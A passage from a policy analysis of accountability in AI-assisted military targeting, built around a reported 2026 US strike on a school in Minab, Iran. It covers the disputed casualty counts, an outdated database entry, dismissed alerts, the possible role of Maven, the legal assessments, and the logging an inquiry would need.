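| Defence ministry | Test results, staffing levels and reports of civilian harm | The system's use across the armed forces |

Commanders need to know more than a system's average accuracy. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. A commander who had seen only the 60 percent figure would not know to slow down when it snowed. The system manager is responsible for passing on such information and acting on it at any hour, but many units may not have one.

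Most of the stops in the table are holds, not vetoes. If the analyst notices that the newest photograph of the workshop is 14 months old, the analyst places a hold, the building comes off tonight's list, and a request for a new photograph goes out. Only the commander can lift the hold before the request is answered, and must record the reason. The commander keeps the authority to decide, but cannot later claim that nobody raised the problem.

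A hold also fills a gap in military law. Soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an analyst's suspicion that a workshop has become a clinic is far from enough to make a strike order clearly unlawful. Without a hold, the analyst can only say nothing or argue with a superior.

Holds take up staff time. If people place one on 5 percent of 340 targets a day, and each takes two hours to resolve, the unit needs 34 hours of extra work a day, or about two more people on duty at all times. Some holds will be mistaken, and a launcher may get away. If a target cannot wait, the commander can lift the hold in seconds but must log a reason. If the commander lifts nearly all holds, or if analysts stop placing them after a colleague gets a bad report for doing so, the arrangement has no effect in practice. The ministry should therefore check how many holds were placed and what happened to the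 people who placed them.

Assigning responsibility depends on records that show which software and version contributed to each target, and what each person had seen when they approved it. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If a military cannot determine whether AI was involved, it cannot tell whether the officer, the commander or the developer was at fault.

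## Investigating a mistaken strike

A strike in southern Iran closely resembles the hypothetical case of the clinic still listed in its target folder as a missile workshop. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The building had once been part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base next door.

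The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, despite strong evidence that it fired the missile. On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. The next day the open-source research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. No other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times then reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

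### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The Iranian authorities' total was 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Their breakdown is inconsistent. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 children had died, but its figures of 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120. Adding the 26 teachers and four parents it also listed gives 150, 18 short of the authorities' total.

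OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) also gives 168 as the total for pupils, staff and others. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. The other counts of children range from 110 to 123, so somebody may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of children.

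In March, NPR reported at least 165 dead in a story carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). The same month, Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gave at least 175. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) counted more than 150, including 120 children. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported at least 156 dead (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026), including 123 children (Zhang, *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

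### From naval base to target

In the table, "established" means that satellite images, video or other public evidence show the event. "Reported" means that the account depends on officials or other sources whom journalists did not name.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence and new entrances separate the school from the base | Established |
| By 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | Established |
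| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school, in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Reported |
| After 2019 | Staff review the site several more times and leave the database unchanged | Reported |
| Weeks before the war | Planners add hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets | Reported |
| Before the strike, date unknown | Staff bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | Reported |
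| Last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers normally check targets again | Unknown whether anyone rechecked this one |
| 28 February, about 10:00–10:45 | The school is hit with between 170 and 264 pupils inside | Strike established; number of missiles uncertain |

Anyone who compared old and new images could easily see that the building had changed. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The Washington Post and outside experts used such a comparison to date the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found that walls built in 2022 cut off a medical clinic from the buildings around it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers had gone, that the school had blue and pink walls and a painted sports field, and that it had been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, still coded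 the building as part of the base. Whoever was responsible for that entry could have corrected it, but no public account identifies them.

One analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that a school seemed to have replaced the naval facility, but recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the main targeting database. This account comes from the fullest public summary, a letter of 13 July from 25 senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published and which relies on press reports. An officer who opened the database would therefore have seen the old label and no sign of the analyst's remark. The analyst may have believed that the note would reach the people who chose targets. It is not known whether the analyst could edit the database or ask someone else to.

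The later reviews are harder to explain. Reviewers may have asked whether the base was still active. It was, so they could have confirmed the compound as a military target without considering each building inside its old boundary. An inquiry would need to establish whether the school had its own entry or shared one with the base.

The reported warnings are the closest thing to a moment when a particular person could have stopped the strike. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly flagged outdated intelligence for re-verification, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If so, the alerts showed that the data was old, though not that the building was a school. The person who dismissed them, or any superior who knew about them, could have asked for a new photograph.

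The workload was heavy. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, describes large amounts of intelligence for each target, some of it several years old, and a rapidly growing target list. But the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If comparing an old photograph with a new one takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Five analysts spending 70 percent of their working day on it could finish in four weeks. The fuller recheck assumed earlier, at two hours per target folder, would take 18 analysts to finish in the same time. Central Command could probably have assigned enough analysts for either check if it had treated the task as necessary.

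According to former military leaders cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), human reviewers usually check planned targets once more in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally send the target for computer-vision analysis, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said whether that happened in this case. The procedure has a serious weakness because the software that best detects changes runs only after a reviewer suspects a problem, and an outdated label gives the reviewer no reason to suspect one.

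People might also have been able to intervene during the attack. Just Security describes three missiles. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Associated Press (2026) says only that at least one American missile struck the school. If Just Security's account is right, some minutes probably passed between the first two impacts. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight, so an operator might have diverted the later missiles, but only with a quick report of what the first had hit. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence "almost immediately" that the site of the school had been struck. An inquiry would have to establish whether that was minutes or hours after the strike.

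### Whether AI played a part

No public evidence shows whether AI helped select the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons during the campaign. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account identifies the school as one of the targets. Just Security reports that investigators were considering an AI-assisted mapping system as a possible source of the error, although officials called this unlikely.

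AI almost certainly did not create the wrong label. The label was correct while the building belonged to the base and became wrong between 2013 and 2016, before Project Maven existed. But software could have made the old label more convincing. If Maven read the DIA's code and placed the building on a newly ranked list, an officer might have mistaken the ranking for a new assessment. Just Security warns that the software may have given the error a "false aura of analytical confidence" in this way.

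The target-development platform in CNN's account is decision-support software whether or not it uses machine learning. An inquiry limited to AI could therefore clear Maven but miss a fault in how other software stored the note or displayed the alerts.

### Human error or a failure of the whole arrangement

Albergotti argues that people are to blame. The article's sources, including former officials, say the mistake lay with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists long before a war. The base was a fixed target of the kind put on these lists, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

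Part of this is persuasive. People classified the building, and people later failed to correct the entry. Software that searched public sources for every target might well have found the school. But software that drew only on the DIA's database would have repeated the mistake, and no one has published a test of how Maven would have handled this building. Reports about the 2019 note, published after Albergotti's article, also weaken the claim that analysts missed the change. At least one analyst apparently saw it, and the organisation failed to use the finding.

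The other reading is that data, software, pace and staffing failed together. Just Security calls the failure systemic because a lawyer who reviewed the target using the DIA's classification would not have found the error either. The American government seems to accept some of this. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

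The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had lost most of its staff the year before the strike. With more people, the office might have asked what the buildings around the base were used for. But the database had already been wrong for about a decade, and the office had not corrected it when fully staffed. To show that the cuts mattered, an inquiry would need evidence that the people who left used to check target lists for Iran, or would have done so before this war.

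In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building as a Yugoslav military agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy's current location, and that one officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Those penalties may have been deserved, but 27 years later the strike at Minab reportedly involved a similar combination of an outdated record and a doubt that did not stop the attack.

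A record of the dismissed alerts would be the best evidence of whether the mistake came from one person's conduct or from the orders and conditions staff worked under. If staff rechecked nearly every flagged target but someone skipped this one, that person's conduct explains much of what happened. If staff dismissed hundreds of alerts, the cause is more likely to be an order, a shortage of analysts, or a display that flagged so many targets that staff came to treat the warnings as routine.

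Investigators could also run a substitution test. They would disguise the folder, mix it with ordinary ones, and give it to officers from another unit, who would have the same display and as much time as the original officer had. If nine out of ten approved it, replacing the original officer would have made little difference. Giving a second group the 2019 note as well would show how much the missing link between the two systems mattered.

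Inspectors could find out whether the school was an isolated error by rechecking a random sample of other entries in the database, but the sample would have to be large. If they rechecked 300 entries and found none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 130 of the 13,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck would have been errors.

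A commander may have set an impossible pace, and in the same strike an officer may have dismissed a warning despite having time to check it. Saying "the system failed" should not excuse either of them.

### What lawyers have concluded

Just Security's March analysis distinguishes a breach of the law of war from a war crime. It treats an attack on a civilian building as a breach on its face, though the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. Failure to check the target is a second possible breach. In Just Security's view, using data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to check, because the site was fixed and recent images were available. Human Rights Watch (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the outdated data. It had earlier asked whether those responsible should have known that the school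 would be full before midday (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

According to the article, the strike is unlikely to have been a war crime under the Rome Statute, since the attackers apparently did not know that the building was a school. The article describes dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, as a more realistic charge if a prosecutor can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the DIA.

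The July reports complicate that assessment. According to the article, commanders were unlikely to be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. An alert that data is old is not such a warning. The 2019 note would have been one, but no public evidence suggests that it reached a commander.

The UN mission went further and concluded that the strike was a war crime. According to YAC News, the mission found that an American Tomahawk had been aimed at the school, and Zhang quotes the mission's description of the site as "clearly identifiable" as civilian. The first finding rules out a stray missile, but people can aim at a building without knowing what it is. The second finding is about what they could have seen. Whether that is enough for a war crime depends partly on whether recklessness counts as intent, and courts have disagreed on that.

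Defense Secretary Hegseth offered a different defence in March, alleging that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the strike relied on old data, because if planners thought the school was a launch site, they knew it was a school. The legal argument continued in November, when *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considered American accountability under humanitarian law.

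### The unpublished inquiry

The military opened a formal investigation in March, and WYSU reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because more examination was needed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

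The senators asked for the full report, a version fit for public release, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all by 20 July. The Pentagon had not released the report by late September, and there is no sign that it has since. It also has not announced that it disciplined anyone. In Tehran, bereaved families and survivors gave evidence at a first civil hearing, which the Iranian state broadcaster reported on 30 November (PressTV's *‘They never came home’* (2026)). An Iranian court has no practical way to obtain the Pentagon's logs.

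Admiral Cooper, who ordered the investigation, leads the command that planned the strike. Such an inquiry can be honest, and its members have access that outsiders lack. But its findings may concern the pace the command set, which is a good reason for someone outside the command to hold the evidence and decide what to publish.

According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have already revised the software in dozens of ways. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. The software can now flag a problem without a reviewer first suspecting one, which addresses the weakness that Albergotti's sources described. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. More flags will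 also achieve little if staff can dismiss them, as they reportedly did in February, so the rules for overriding flags matter at least as much as the software.

### The record an inquiry needs

Most of the open questions about Minab concern what somebody saw or did at a screen. Interviews months later are a poor way to answer them, since people forget and have reasons to protect themselves. The table lists what a targeting system would have to record at the time for investigators to answer these questions.

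| Record | Contents | Question it would answer at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions and dates | Every earlier version of the entry, who changed it, and the date of each source behind it | When did anyone last check the building against new evidence? |
| Material in other systems | Notes and images of the same site, and who could open them | Could anyone at Central Command have found the 2019 note? |
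| Display | An image of each reviewer's screen, with the software and model versions | Did Maven suggest the building, and under what label? |
| Warnings and overrides | When each alert appeared, who dismissed it, and on whose instruction | Who chose expediency, and for how many targets? |
| Time | How long each folder was open, and how many others the reviewer handled that shift | Was there time to look? |
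| Names | Who judged the building's use, who estimated civilian harm, and who approved the strike | Who could have stopped it? |
| Reasons | A short statement about this target, written before the strike | What did the approver believe was there? |
| Events after launch | The time of each launch and impact, and any report from the scene | Could anyone have diverted a later missile? |

For the hypothetical clinic, a useful entry might read: "Folder version 7. Newest image 14 months old. Age warning shown at 09:12 and dismissed at 09:13 by the targeting officer, on the operations chief's instruction to clear all age warnings by noon. Folder open for 70 seconds; 61 other targets reviewed that shift." An investigator who had only "approved, 09:14" would probably start with the officer, while the longer entry would also lead the investigator to the operations chief.

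Keeping such records takes little storage or extra work. If five people review each of 1,000 targets in a day and each review produces one two-megabyte screen image, the images fill ten gigabytes, less than an ordinary memory card holds. The software can record almost everything in the table automatically, apart from the reasons and some of the instructions. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since the logs would reveal sources and methods. That justifies restricting who can read them, but investigators with clearance can still use them and publish a summary.

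The log can show a folder open for half an hour while the officer was on the phone, and an image of a screen does not show which part of it anyone read. People who expect an inquiry may also write down reasons meant to protect themselves. Investigators therefore still need interviews, but they can check what people remember against what was on the screen.

The system should lock a target's records as soon as there is a credible report of civilian deaths, and send a copy to an office outside the command. Nobody who approved the strike should be able to edit or delete the records. The system should also keep records of the targets that reviewers rejected. Without those, investigators could not tell how often the kind of warning that staff ignored at Minab had stopped a strike on a school.
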